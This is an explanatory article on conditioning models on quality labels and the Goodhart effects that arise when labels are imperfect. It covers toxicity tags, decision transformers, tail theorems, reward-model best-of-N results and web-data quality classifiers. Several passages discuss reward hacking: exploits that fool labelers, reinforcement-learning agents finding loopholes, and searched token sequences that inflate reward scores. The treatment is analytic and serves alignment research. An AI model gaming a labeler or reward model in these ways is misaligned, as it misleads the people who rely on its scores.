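# Quality labels as imperfect proxies: what a model gives when asked for its best-rated output

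## What it means to ask a model for its best-labelled output

Machine-learning models usually learn from data of mixed quality. Text from the web includes insults and mistakes, and a robot's recorded practice includes failed attempts. Developers can discard the poor items, or they can keep everything, tag each item with a quality label (a mark or number for how good it is), and later ask the trained model for output like the items with the best label. Researchers call such a request conditioning. It can make a model's output better than the average training example, but the labels come from an imperfect judge, and some items get the top label without deserving it.

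*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The researchers split 3.3 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of general text into sentences and scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier, a neural network that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful. They put a "good" token in front of each sentence whose score was low enough to pass a threshold and a "bad" token in front of the rest, then trained a small language model to predict the marked text. Finally, they gave the model the "good" token and let it continue. The same classifier gave its writing an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model.

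The classifier here is the labeler, meaning whatever assigns the quality label. In *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the labeler is a 30-billion-parameter language model that grades documents from 1 to 5 based on qualities such as writing style, expertise and accuracy. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the labelers are people at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, who grade recorded robot episodes from 1 to 5 and mark the stretches that contain mistakes. In a video game, the labeler is the scoring rule.

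True quality is what the people using the label want it to measure, and the label can differ from it in quite ordinary ways. In another of their experiments, Korbak and colleagues scored code with a program that counts violations of the Python style guide. Code with no violations can still compute the wrong answer.

### Conditional training, step by step

In conditional training, a developer scores the data, attaches a quality label to each item, and trains a model to predict each item given its label. The user can then choose which label to request when using the model.

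The training step barely differs from the usual one. An ordinary language model learns by adjusting its parameters to raise log π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to a document x. Conditional training inserts the labels into the document and raises

log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

where x₁ is the first sentence, c₁ its label, and so on. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it learns which sentences tend to follow "good" and which tend to follow "bad". At use the developer fixes c₁ as "good" and samples what comes next.

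The "good" token works only through that association. If someone swapped the two tokens throughout the data, prompting with "bad" would yield polite text. The scheme can also use more than two labels, or label whole documents instead of sentences. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents, but Cui and colleagues put one label before each document and used five levels, from "low" to "high".

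### The same procedure with returns

Reinforcement learning deals with agents that act step by step and collect rewards along the way. The return is the total reward over one attempt at a task, and a policy is the rule that picks the agent's next action. Most methods in this field push the policy directly towards higher returns. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, started from a different observation: a mediocre attempt is a poor example of how to do well, but a perfect example of how to get a mediocre return. Once each attempt carries its return as a label, every attempt becomes usable training data. They trained a policy to predict the recorded actions given the situation and the return, then asked it for high returns. (In their full method the policy's new attempts also go back into the data.)

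*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known return-conditioned policy. The policy uses a transformer, the network design behind current language models, and treats a recorded attempt as a sequence to predict. Each time step has three entries: the reward still to come before the attempt ends (the return-to-go), the state of the environment, and the action taken. The model learns to predict each action from the recent entries before it. To use the model, someone enters a target return and the starting state. The model produces an action, the environment gives a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target before asking for the next action. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 3, the next target is 97.

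Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shortest-path problem. The training data are random walks on a network of points, with no expert examples, and each step spent away from the goal lowers the reward by one. The model still produces optimal paths when asked for the highest return available at each point, because some of the random walks happened to take a short route for part of the way.

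### Why developers label instead of imitating

A model trained only to imitate its data will produce good and bad work about as often as they appear in the data, because nothing in its training favours the better examples. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), writing about *π∗0.6*, another robot model from Physical Intelligence, say that an imitating policy can at best match its demonstrations.

Asking for the best output helps more when the attempts in the training data vary, and changes little when they are all much alike. Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with plain imitation on simulated robots, using a scale on which 100 is an expert's score. One dataset held everything an agent had done while learning, including its clumsy early attempts. On those data the decision transformer scored 82.7 with a one-legged hopping robot, and imitation scored 27.6. On data from a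 single mediocre policy, the scores for the same robot were 67.6 and 63.9. For two other simulated robots, imitation was slightly ahead on data of this second kind.

Chen and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative, filtering, by training imitators on only the top 10, 25 or 40 percent of the data by return. The decision transformer usually came close to the best of them, which fits the view that conditioning amounts to picking out a subset. But filtering requires someone to choose the cut-off in advance, and it discards whatever could have been learned from the weaker items. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry folding, training on the best 30 percent of episodes, then the best 50, the best 80, and finally all of them. With quality labels, the robot kept improving as the data grew, even though average quality fell, whereas added data could make it worse if there were no labels.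 When the robot is working, its quality setting is always 5, the top score. Labels also help language models. In one of Cui and colleagues' comparisons, they raised a benchmark average from 43.1 to 48.7.

### What the request amounts to

Bayes' rule states exactly what a request for the best label returns, if the model has learned its data perfectly:

p(x | best label) = p(best label | x) · p(x) / p(best label)

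Here x is any possible output. The term p(x) is the base distribution, or how often the model would produce x if nobody requested a label. The term p(best label | x) is the chance that the labeler gives x its top mark. The denominator is the share of the base distribution that earns the top mark, called the selection fraction and written q. Since q is the same for every x, the rule often appears in a shorter form:

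p(x | best label) ∝ p(best label | x) p(x)

In words, the user is asking for whatever earned the label, in proportion to how common it was.

The formula does not include true quality, which affects the result only through the labeler. An output that fools the labeler is therefore treated the same as one that deserves its label. Such an output is called an exploit because it scores high by taking advantage of a flaw in the labeler or the environment, without being good. An example is an insult worded so that a toxicity classifier misses it. Suppose that 1 text in 100 earns the top label, and that 1 text in 1,000 is an exploit that always earns it. Exploits then make up 0.1 percent of what the model ordinarily writes but 10 percent of what it writes when asked for the top label, because the request excludes every text without that label and keeps all the exploits.

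This is a form of Goodhart's law, which warns against using measures as targets. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their basic model, someone cannot observe the goal and so accepts every case whose proxy reaches a threshold. The "good" token selects outputs in the same way. Such selection can fail because a high score partly reflects luck or measurement error, which they call regressional Goodhart, or because the highest scores come from unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, which they call extremal Goodhart. An exploit is typically one of these unusual cases.

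### Sampling and searching

People who favour conditioning on safety grounds accept that it can return exploits, and their argument is about which ones. Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, illustrates this with two ways to get a picture of a cat. The first is to adjust an image's pixels until a classifier's "cat" output is as high as possible, which produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that no one would take for a cat. The second is to train a model on captioned images and sample an image from it whose caption would be "cat", which produces a normal cat.

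In terms of Bayes' rule, the pixel search uses p(best label | x) and drops p(x). Nguyen, Clune and colleagues worked this out for image generation in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016). Their procedure changes an image in small steps, each combining a move towards realistic images of any class, a move towards images that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, and a little random noise. Without the first move and the noise, the procedure follows only the classifier and produces "fooling" images, which the classifier labels with high confidence but a person can't recognize. A good model of p(x) keeps the process among realistic images.

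The same term limits how often conditioning produces exploits. If two outputs are equally certain to get the top label, conditioning preserves their relative frequency in the data. A search for the highest score doesn't account for frequency, so it will select an output that appeared once in a billion examples, or never, if it scores slightly higher than the rest. Marks applies this to agents. If the demonstrators never knocked over a vase, a model of their behaviour is unlikely to knock one over, even where doing so would raise the score. He expects the same of reward hacking, which is collecting reward through loopholes. A commenter objected that an agent that had once stumbled on a very high-reward hack would immediately switch to it. Marks replied that a decision transformer imitates past attempts that obtained the requested return, rather than planning how to obtain it.

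Marks offers this as a sketch that needs testing, and it assumes that decision transformers typically learn from human play. But Chen and colleagues took their Atari data from the training history of a reinforcement-learning agent, and Ai and colleagues included episodes from robots trained with reinforcement learning. Such agents do search for reward, and any loophole they found is in the data with a high return attached. Conditioning does not look for new exploits, but a request for high returns will bring back the ones these agents found. Steiner (2022), in *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, was more cautious. He preferred conditioning to reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model to raise its score under human ratings) for the language models of the time, but thought the choice much less clear for agents acting in the real world.

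Sampling can also become more like searching for the outputs most likely to earn the best label. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) describes a setting, β, that strengthens the request for that label when the model is used. In the notation above, the model samples in proportion to p(x) · p(best label | x)^β. Setting β to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and raising it gives the label more weight relative to the base distribution. At very large values, the model produces only the outputs it rates most certain to earn the label. Amin and colleagues warn that high settings push a robot's actions to the edges of what it has learned and make its behaviour aggressive, so they mainly adjust the threshold for a good label instead. Ai and colleagues use moderate settings, from 1.3 to 2.2.

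All of this assumes a model that has learned its data well. Real models fall short in at least two ways, the first being that some ignore the label. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) examines policies conditioned on the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. In a simple version modelled on Kumar and colleagues' method, replacing the true advantages with random numbers left the direction of the training updates almost unchanged. The policy had largely fallen back on unconditioned behaviour, so it produced roughly average actions when asked for the best ones.

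The other failure bears directly on the safety argument. As Marks notes, the worse a model fits its training data, the more it tends to take actions that no human demonstrator would have tried. Those actions come from the model's errors, so their absence from the data does not prevent them.

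## How a high score divides between real quality and error

A request for the best label returns whatever earned that label, so its value depends on what kinds of items score high. The usual way to study this is to write each item's score as a sum:

U = V + X

Let U be the score, V the item's true quality, and X the label error, which is the part of the score that does not reflect true quality. When a code grader gives full marks to a program that computes the wrong answer, V is low and X is high. Suppose the top label goes to every item that scores at least t. When asked for that label, a model that has learned its data perfectly produces items with average quality E[V | U ≥ t], the mean of V among items that score at least t. Raising t makes the request more extreme and the selection fraction q smaller. Whether it also raises average quality depends on how common large errors are and whether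 they fall more often on good items or bad ones.

### Quality and error as bell curves

Suppose that V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and X a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². Suppose also that the two are independent, so that an item's quality gives no information about its error. An item with score u and quality v must have an error of u − v, which makes the relative likelihood of each possible v

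exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(u − v)²/2σ²)

As a function of v, this is another bell curve. Its mean lies at its peak, where v = (u − v)/σ², and solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = u/(1 + σ²)

If error varies as much as quality does (σ² = 1), an item that scores 6 has an average quality of 3, and the other 3 points are error. If σ² is 4, the same score means an average quality of only 1.2. The gap between score and quality grows with the score, which is the regressional Goodhart effect. Asking for a higher score still gets better items on average, but each extra point of score adds only 0.5 points of quality when σ² is 1 and 0.2 when σ² is 4.

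The straight line comes from how quickly bell curves fall. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) explains that among items at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are 5 or more above it. An extreme value of either component is so rare that a high total most likely comes from a moderate amount of each. With σ² = 1, V = 5 and X = 5 is about 70 billion times as common as V = 0 and X = 10.

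### Errors that come in large jumps

A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). Suppose quality V and error X are independent and both have the heavy-tailed density proportional to 1/(1 + x⁴). A score of 10 is then about 39 times as likely to come from V = 0 and X = 10 as from V = 5 and X = 5. With tails like these, a high score usually comes from a very large value of either V or X, and if X takes very large values more often than V, the large value is usually error.

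Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens to E[V | U ≥ t] in the limit. Their Theorem 5 deals with heavy-tailed error and has these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. As x grows, the chance that the sum of two independent errors exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single error does. In other words, when the sum is huge, one of the two errors has usually done it alone.
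- V has a lighter tail than X by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V], the average of the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart because selecting for high U no longer raises the average V.

This happens because quality barely changes an item's chance of passing. An item of quality v passes the threshold t if its error exceeds t − v. Suppose the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t³. At a threshold of 100, an extra point of quality raises an item's chance of passing by only 3 percent. Good and bad items therefore pass at nearly the same rate, and those that pass look like a random draw from the base distribution. The condition on V's tail ensures that items good enough to pass on quality alone are too rare to change this.

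Their Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error, where P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows. If V and X are again independent, and V has a finite mean and no upper bound, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit, whatever the shape of V's tail. Bell-curve error meets the condition. With a variance of 1 and a threshold of 6, an item of quality 1 needs an error above 5, while an item of quality 0 needs an error above 6, which is about 290 times as rare. This ratio increases with the threshold, so weaker items make up a shrinking share of those that pass.

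Both results hold in the limit, so heavy-tailed error can look harmless until selection becomes strong. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection, which draws N items and keeps the one with the highest score. This is similar to conditioning on the top 1/N of scores. They gave quality twice the standard deviation of error and raised N to 65,536. Quality rose throughout when error followed a bell curve. In six combinations involving moderately heavy-tailed error, quality rose and then fell, with the decline starting around N = 100 to 1,000 in five of them and around 100,000 in the sixth. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never noticeably improved quality.

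Neither theorem covers error whose tails fall exactly as fast as an exponential. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out this case in *Whether or Where?* for quality that has an upper limit. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, that a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the labeler adds independent error. As the score rises, the share of correct answers approaches 100 percent if the error follows a bell curve and falls back to 50 percent if it is heavy-tailed. If the error has exponential tails that shrink by a factor of e per point, the share levels off at 73 percent, because a very high score is e times as likely to come from a correct answer as from a wrong one, however high it is.

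Gui and colleagues also found that if the error is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward, a higher score never means lower expected quality, whatever the distribution of quality. Normal and double exponential errors are log-concave, but heavy-tailed errors are not. For any error that is not log-concave, there is some mix of good and bad items for which expected quality falls as the score rises over part of the range.

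El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), a technical follow-up to the 2023 essay, shows that selection can do worse on average than picking at random only if error depends on quality. If error is independent, then for any fixed error x, an output passes only if V ≥ t − x, and selecting for higher V cannot lower its mean. With heavy-tailed error, stronger selection can still lose the gains from milder selection.

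*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-N selection avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart when the tails of the reward fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), which allows heavy tails if θ is below 1. This is compatible with the heavy-tail theorem, because the paper's bound, of order (log N)^(1/θ), limits how high the reward can climb but doesn't determine how much of that reward is quality. Theorem 5 applies to errors with tails of this kind, and quality still returns to average in that case.

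### A small group of exploits

Exploits break the independence assumption, because an item that fools the labeler has a large error precisely when its quality is poor. In a simple example, 999 of every 1,000 items have quality and error drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The remaining item is an exploit with quality −1 and a score drawn from a bell curve with mean 6 and variance 1.

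| Threshold t | Share of all items that pass (q) | Exploits among those that pass | Mean true quality | Mean true quality without exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.3% | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 5.6% | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.33% | 29% | 1.26 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 0.10% | 81% | −0.28 | 2.68 |
| 6 | 0.05% | 98% | −0.91 | 3.15 |

The row for a threshold of 4 shows how the calculation works. Ordinary scores have variance 2, so about 0.234 percent of all items are ordinary and pass. Exploits make up 0.1 percent of all items and nearly all of them pass, which adds 0.098 percent. Exploits are therefore 0.098/0.331, or 29 percent, of the items that pass. By the bell-curve formula, the ordinary items that pass have a mean quality of 2.21, half their mean score. Averaging 71 percent at 2.21 with 29 percent at −1 gives a mean quality of 1.26.

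Mean quality peaks at a threshold a little above 3 and then falls sharply. At a threshold of 5, it is below the base distribution's average, which is almost exactly 0. Exploits make up 81 percent of the items that pass this threshold, about 800 times their 0.1 percent share of all items (conditioning can never multiply a group's share by more than 1/q). This happens without a heavy tail, since every score in the example comes from a bell curve.

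If the threshold kept rising, ordinary items would eventually become the majority above it again, because their scores have a larger variance than those of the exploits and therefore a longer tail. But this happens only above a score of about 18.7, which roughly one item in 10³⁹ reaches, so nobody would ever see it.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) studied the same kind of contest with real scores. They scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model, using six reward models. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict how highly people would rate a response. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

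That combination produces a rise followed by a fall. Suppose that the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, those of wrong answers one with μ_w and σ_w, and that μ_c > μ_w but σ_c < σ_w. With a few samples, the higher mean favours correct answers. With many, the wider spread produces the highest score, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover at

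N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

The number of samples at which wrong answers catch up with right ones is sensitive to the spread of each group's scores. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers catch up after about 7 samples if their standard deviation is 1.5, but after about 3,000 if it is 1.25. So a developer who knew the exact average scores of both groups, but not the spreads, still wouldn't know how extreme a request was safe.

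### How the independence assumption fails

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that quality and error are unlikely to be independent in the cases people worry about. A smiling face usually indicates a happy person, but it would not in a world full of inanimate copies of faces. Similarly, an expert's judgement of a research plan may be sound until the plan contains skilled manipulation. The essay acknowledges that more complicated plans probably vary more in quality and are harder to evaluate.

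Kwa and colleagues give an example in which mean quality does not grow without limit as the score u rises, even though the labeler is right on average at every level of quality and its errors are always light-tailed. Let quality V follow a bell curve with variance 1. Items with V between −1 and 1 get an error from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other items get no error, so the labeler is perfect on the best items. If the error applied to every item independently, mean quality at score u would be u/5, which grows without limit.

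Kwa and colleagues state that E[V | U ≥ t] goes to 0 in this example. The calculation gives 1 instead. An item outside the middle range can score u only by having quality u, which becomes vanishingly rare compared with a middling item that gets a large error. Among the middling items, the relative likelihood of quality v at score u is

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(u − v)²/8), which is proportional to exp(uv/4 − 5v²/8)

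The factor exp(uv/4) gives more weight to higher quality v, and more strongly as the score u rises. At a score of 20, a quality of 1 is about 79 times as likely as a quality of 0, so items concentrate near the top of the middle range. Mean quality is about 0.29 at a score of 4, 0.56 at 10, 0.77 at 20 and 0.91 at 50, compared with 0.8, 2, 4 and 10 if the error were independent. Quality stops growing with either limit, so the argument survives the correction. This happens because the labeler is more accurate on the best items, which no longer receive large upward errors and are outscored by middling items that do.

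A rule that Gui and colleagues derive for answers that are either right or wrong leads to the same conclusion. Under this rule, the group with the heaviest tail best explains an extreme score, with ties broken first by larger spread and then by higher quality. In Kwa's example, the middle range has the larger spread, and the highest quality within it is 1.

By the same rule, if errors follow a bell curve and vary most for the worst items, quality at the top of the score range approaches that of the worst items. When Gui and colleagues simulated this, quality rose and then fell within 512 samples in four of six settings. In one failing case the scores still had a ranking accuracy of 83 percent, so a labeler can be fairly accurate overall and still fail at the top. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes a more extreme case, in which very bad items receive enormous errors that are equally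 likely to raise or lower their scores. Strong selection then does worse than chance, even though the labeler is unbiased at every quality level.

These examples are hard to reconcile with a result in Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the independence assumption and reports that dependence does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. That would be false as a claim about mean quality among top scorers. All the distributions in Kwa's example are light-tailed, yet dependence limits mean quality to 1, when it would otherwise grow without bound.

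### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores. They used a small reward model based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the small model's scores looked like a bell curve. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers then had the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat generate 16,000 short sequences, which resemble real outputs much more closely. Starling's scores on these looked roughly like a bell curve too.

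Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs by changing tokens step by step to raise the reward. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own outputs, and the chatbot would produce it about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. They calculated that if a model used this sequence 1 percent of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.02 and its divergence from the original chatbot (a standard measure of how far its behaviour had moved) would be 13.35 nats. They note that conditioning on the best 1 output in 630,000 causes the same divergence and yields far more reward. The search therefore found nothing relevant to a model that samples from its base distribution.

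Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, and that this strongly suggests light-tailed error. This inference could fail because heavy-tailed quality V and heavy-tailed error X can cancel to give a light-tailed score, though they think this unlikely in practice. A more serious problem is that error may depend on quality. Experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2023 had found that optimizing too hard against small reward models lowers true quality, which light-tailed error independent of quality cannot explain. Kwa and colleagues suggest that features which raise the error also make the output worse.

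Rare exploits are also easy to miss. If one output in a million gets an undeservedly high score from a reward model, a sample of 16,000 has a 98 percent chance of containing no such output. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that adding a heavy-tailed component to bell-curve error, however rarely it occurs, eventually brings the quality of the selected items back to the average. But the component has little effect on selection among N items until N approaches the inverse of its frequency, so no finite sample can guarantee that a more extreme request will be safe.

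Estimates of tail shape are fragile as well. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had four language models complete 30,000 prompts each and scored the results with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. Zhou estimated the tail index, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative when there is an upper limit. On Detoxify's probabilities, the index was between 0.91 and 1.21, which looks like a very heavy tail, but probabilities cannot exceed 1 and toxic texts pile up just below that limit. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no limit, the index fell to between −0.18 and 0.

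Small samples also made the estimates unreliable. A pilot with 2,000 prompts showed a difference of 0.28 between a model and a slightly disturbed copy of it, which fell to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. Zhou's formula gives a minimum of 1,570 observations above the cut-off in each tail for detecting a difference of 0.1 between them. The 2024 study's 16,000 generated sequences would supply 800 if the cut-off were the top 5 percent. Zhou still considers the 2024 conclusion consistent with the new results, because the 2024 reward scores had no upper limit to distort them. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), Hsu, Lei and Chen estimate the tail separately for each prompt, which requires even more caution with small samples.

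Converting probabilities to log-odds changes how heavy the tail appears but leaves every item's rank unchanged, so the top 1 percent contains the same items before and after. Selection depends only on ranks, as Gui and colleagues emphasise. Where someone can verify the quality of the top-ranked items, checking it directly is therefore more informative than measuring the weight of the tail.

Gui and colleagues used public data covering 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions all involved Python programming problems. In one, accuracy peaked when the reward model chose between 2 responses and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. In three others, choosing by score lowered accuracy regardless of the number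 of responses. One of these three involved a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, like the one whose scores had looked light-tailed in 2024. Choosing the best of 32 programs by its scores lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random.

In a separate test on mathematics problems, the reward model Tulu-3 8B chose among up to 256 answers per problem. When it saw both question and answer, accuracy did not decline reliably. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and then fell by 6 points. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format caused no reliable decline, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The same labeler can therefore behave differently at the top of its range on the same items, depending on how they are presented.

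Gui and colleagues also tested which warning signs predict that less selection would be better, scoring each on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the score tail, which can be measured without knowing the right answers, scored 0.355, worse than guessing. The correctness of the top-ranked responses on half the data scored 0.983 at predicting the other half, and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972.

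## What learned quality classifiers score highest

For web text, the labeler is usually a small classifier, and how developers train it largely determines which documents score highest. They can't write a formula for good writing, so they collect a small set of documents they consider good and train the classifier to distinguish these from a large, unsorted set of web documents. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data this way, and Meta did the same for LLaMA.

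Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. Their unsorted set was RedPajama-V2, which contains 32 trillion tokens of web text. One of their trusted sets was OpenOrca, which contains 3 million instructions with answers from language models. They used sBert, a small network, to represent the content of each document as 384 numbers. They then drew equal numbers of documents from the two sets and fit a logistic regression, which uses the 384 numbers to estimate the probability that a document came from the trusted set. This probability is the document's score. Finally, they scored the web text and trained a language model on the top-scoring fraction, k, which is the same as the selection fraction q.

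The classifier learns whatever features separate one set from the other, whether or not they have anything to do with accuracy or good writing.

### Why the top score goes to unusual text

Let p_trusted(x) be how common a document x is in the trusted set, and p_unsorted(x) how common it is in the unsorted one. Half of the classifier's training examples come from each set, so Bayes' rule gives the chance that x came from the trusted set as

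s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_unsorted(x))

An ideal classifier gives a document x the score p_trusted(x)/(p_trusted(x) + p_unsorted(x)). This equals r/(1 + r), where r = p_trusted(x)/p_unsorted(x). The score rises with r, so the classifier ranks documents by that ratio alone. A document can therefore score high because it is common in the trusted set or because it is rare on the web.

Suppose that explanatory articles make up 30 percent of the trusted set and 10 percent of the web, while short questions with worked answers make up 5 percent of the trusted set and 0.1 percent of the web. The articles are 3 times as common in the trusted set as on the web, and they score 0.75. The questions are 50 times as common and score 0.98, even though the trusted set contains six times as many articles. A developer who keeps the top 10.1 percent of the web gets both kinds of text in the same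 proportions as on the web, so about 1 percent of the result is questions. A developer who keeps only the top 0.1 percent gets only questions.

The general formula has the same two features. If the filter keeps every document whose ratio is at least τ, the documents it keeps have the distribution

p_kept(x) = p_unsorted(x)/k = p_trusted(x)/(k · r(x))

and everything else has probability zero. So the filter drops the part of the trusted set that looks like the ordinary web, and it doesn't reproduce the proportions of the rest.

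### Better test scores, worse predictions of the trusted set

To test how this affects a language model, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with five different trusted sets and various values of k. They always kept enough text that no text was repeated in training. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of multiple-choice school science questions, and its loss on the trusted set, which is lower when the model predicts that text better.

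Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was openwebmath, a trusted set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy dipped at the smallest values of k. The researchers think the filter was by then selecting text that was too specialised.

The loss, by contrast, fell at first and then rose as the filters became stricter for four of the five trusted sets. It kept falling only when ARC-Easy itself was the trusted set. With OpenOrca and with KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-heavy documents, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

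If a model has learned its filtered data perfectly, its loss on the trusted set is

H(trusted) + KL(trusted ‖ kept)

The first term is constant, so any rise in the loss comes from the second, a divergence that is large when text common in the trusted set is rare in the filtered data. A rising loss therefore means that stricter filtering is moving the data away from the text it is supposed to resemble.

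Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile, the trusted set, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the bottom-scoring group. Averaging over the groups gives the U-shaped curve. In effect, the filter also selects within the trusted set, keeping the documents least like the web.

The researchers argue that this hidden filtering is useful because the web contains a lot of noise, so trusted documents that resemble it are probably the weaker ones. In support, they report that further training an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, while training on the full set did not. They also tried CRISP, a method that selects web text to match the trusted set as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, training on CRISP's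 selection gave better predictions of OpenOrca but lower benchmark accuracy than training on the classifier's selection.

The researchers also compared a model trained on filtered text with one trained directly on a large trusted set. The model trained on filtered text was more accurate, scoring 53.8 percent against 50.1. No hand-picked collection was large enough for this test, so they built the trusted set from the top 20 percent of web text as ranked by an OpenOrca classifier. To produce the filtered text, they trained a second classifier on that set and kept the top 1 percent. The result is evidence that a second, stricter round of filtering can help, but not that filtered web text beats a carefully curated library of the same size.

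In another test, Nait Saada and colleagues divided web text into separate bands by OpenOrca score and trained a model on each. Models trained on some of the middle bands predicted text from the top 5 percent better than a model trained on that top 5 percent, possibly because the middle bands are more varied. They conclude that filtering is mainly valuable for removing bad text, and they advise against trying to select a tiny "golden" subset. Their ARC-Easy scores support the first point better than the second, since accuracy mostly kept rising as k shrank.

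### When stricter filtering lowers test scores

An older experiment did find a decline. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on web text filtered by a classifier like GPT-3's. The mildest filter discarded 41 percent of documents and the strictest 93 percent. Average accuracy across 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter got stricter. Every model was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, so a shortage of data can't explain the fall.

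Gao attributed the decline to regressional Goodhart. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, that effect would only slow the improvement, so something else must have contributed. Gao's follow-up test suggests that the classifier favoured text resembling its trusted set, OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As the filter became stricter, the share of documents resembling books stayed steady at first and then dropped sharply, and the share resembling medical abstracts dropped even earlier. A filter that recognised good writing of every kind should have raised both shares, because junk text resembles neither.

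The choice of tests helps reconcile the two studies. Gao's 13 tasks included predicting the last word of passages from novels and answering questions about medical research, and accuracy on the medical task fell abruptly. Nait Saada and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ARC-Easy. On a wider range of benchmarks, they found that no trusted set was best for every task. Strict filtering appears to help on tests that resemble the text the classifier favours, but it can hurt on others.

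Strict filtering also leaves less text to learn from. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1 percent of the sample. They trained models of various sizes until the results stopped improving, which meant repeating the same text many times. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, but a model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filtered versions.

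Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted three other text collections, including one of web pages that a classifier had selected as educational. The discarded text helped the models predict even these pages, which are the kind a filter would keep. They estimate that for one Common Crawl collection, a model trained on all 240 trillion tokens would beat one trained on a moderately filtered version only after about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise that divides web text into twenty quality tiers and repeats the better tiers more often. In its experiments, the best setting kept the top three tiers at the smallest scale and the top six at the largest.

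### Length and style

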